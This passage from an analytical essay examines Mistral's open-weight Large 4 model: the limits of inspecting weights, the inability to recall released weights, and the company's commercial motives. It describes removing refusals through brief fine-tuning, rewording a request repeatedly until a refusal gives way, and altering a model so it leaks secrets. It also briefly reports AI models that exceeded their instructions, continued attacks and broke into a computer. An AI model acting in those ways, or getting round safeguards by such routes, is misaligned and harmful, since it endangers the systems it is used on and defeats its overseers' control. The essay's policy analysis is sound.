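Open weights also make independent testing easier. Mistral's commercial terms forbid security testing of its platform without permission, as do the terms of most platforms tracked in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions*. But a researcher who has the weights can run thousands of tests on a private copy, study the model's internal activity and publish the results, even if they embarrass the company. Researchers who evaluate Anthropic's and OpenAI's models depend much more on the companies' cooperation.

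But unlike the source code of an ordinary program, the weights are a trillion numbers that nobody can read through to see what the model will do. In his own sales pitch, Stock warned that someone could alter a model's behaviour so that it passed a company's secrets to outsiders, and he questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese open models. Customers would not need to trust the supplier if they could easily find such a fault by inspecting the weights. His warning applies to any open model, including Mistral's.

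Mistral responds that it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe, with a "clear lineage from inception to release". Having a known developer under European law gives users some reason to trust Mistral, but it doesn't let them check the model. NVIDIA's page for Mistral Large 3 lists the training data as undisclosed.

### The case against

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when tests showed that it exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found after release that Mythos 5 tended to continue attacks, and could have withdrawn the model or added new checks. If Mistral discovered a similar fault in Large 4, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

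Users can also remove the safeguards. Mistral trained Large 4 to refuse malicious requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further. Researchers have shown with many open models that brief training on examples of obedient answers removes most refusals. The 96.6% figure would not apply to a model retrained this way.

An attacker with a private copy of the model has an advantage even without modifying it. A model that refuses 96.6% of malicious requests answers the other 3.4%. If someone rewords a request 20 times, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of getting at least one answer is about 50%. Mistral might close an account on its own service after 19 refused requests, but it doesn't see requests made to a private copy.

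Mistral can reply that criminals gain little from Large 4, because they could already download models that are about as good. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, confirm and repair software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 56%. These figures, from Mistral's own release, seem to conflict with Stock's statement to Fortune that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cyber work, but they support the argument that publishing it added little danger.

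The argument gets weaker as Mistral's models improve. The company says it is committed to building "the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". If it caught up with Anthropic and kept that promise, it would be the first to release models with such abilities in a form no one could withdraw, and it could no longer say that attackers already had those abilities. Mistral could avoid this by deciding in advance which test results would make it keep a model's weights private. Developers usually set such limits in a safety framework.

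### What Mistral stands to gain

On 8 September 2026, three weeks before the CNBC interview, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, which Mistral called the largest ever for a European technology company. Much of the money is for computing power to train stronger models, so a general slowdown would have delayed the training that investors had just funded.

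Mistral still has a lot of catching up to do. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In a blind comparison of coding answers, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. According to Nolan, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis rated the October preview about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but found that it cost over four times as much per task as comparable open models.

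Large 4 compares much better with other open models. It roughly ties with GLM-5.3, the leading Chinese rival, on a broader set of coding tests and uses 47% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write, and that customers pay for). Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, which Stock called a fraction of what its competitors use. The 13-point improvement in three weeks also makes Mensch's talk of catching up within months more plausible than the gap alone suggests, though Anthropic and OpenAI are improving their models too.

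Mistral can't yet offer the most capable model, so it markets itself on independence. In its funding announcement, it promises that customers will never be "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) also presented European "sovereignty" as the company's way of winning customers. Reports that an American model broke into a computer, or that Washington switched one off, therefore help Mistral commercially.

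Mistral's independence is only partial. It trains on chips from Nvidia, which is also an investor, as are the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Salesforce Ventures. Funds managed by BlackRock became investors in September. A customer who has downloaded Large 4 can keep using it whatever these investors want, but Mistral needs a continuing supply of American chips to build the model's successor.

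The European Commission also has an interest in Mistral's success. Its Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the September round, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also enforces the EU AI Act against Mistral and its American rivals. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which gives the Commission some separation from the investment. Still, an objection similar to Karpf's about evaluators who depend on Anthropic applies to the Commission, and American companies under Commission investigation will probably raise it. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it asked Mistral the same questions about test environments that it asked those companies.

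### The motive argument applied to Mistral

Reassurance, like a warning, is weak evidence when the speaker would profit from it whether or not it is true. Mensch had a product to sell, a large investment to justify and a new model coming out a week after the interview. He would probably have said that containment was enough and a slowdown unnecessary even if he had private doubts, so his opinion alone should not make anyone more confident that containment is enough.

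The timing of their statements is poor evidence against either Mensch or Amodei, because AI companies raise money and launch products so often that almost any public statement will fall close to one or the other. Critics pointed to Anthropic's share sale when Amodei asked for a slower pace, and by that standard Mensch's timing looks just as convenient.

The summer's fears could benefit Mistral too. Dotan and colleagues wrote in September that the "panicky climate around AI risk" was good for selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber-defence tools. Mistral launched the open version of Large 4 with the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders", and its monitoring is worth more to customers who worry about agents. Mistral does best commercially if fear of agents is strong enough that businesses buy controls, but not so strong that governments slow down development or restrict open weights.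 Mensch's position in the interview closely matches that interest.

Mensch's commercial interest does not fully explain his position. A slowdown that applied only to the leading American companies would have helped Mistral more than almost any other policy, and he could have asked for one. Instead he rejected slowing down as a remedy. He may have expected any limit to reach Mistral eventually, or he may believe what he says.

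None of this makes Mensch wrong about containment. Blocking internet access would have stopped the Claude models, whether or not Mistral profits from saying so. Outsiders can test his advice by trying it, and OpenAI has already adopted much of it.

Mistral could show that it is sincere by doing something that costs it money. OpenAI cancelled a release, and Anthropic published faults in its own models that nobody else had found. Mistral could search its test records for intrusions and publish the results, or let an outside evaluator do it. Withholding the weights of a model that had failed a safety test would be even more convincing, since open weights are a large part of what Mistral promises its customers.
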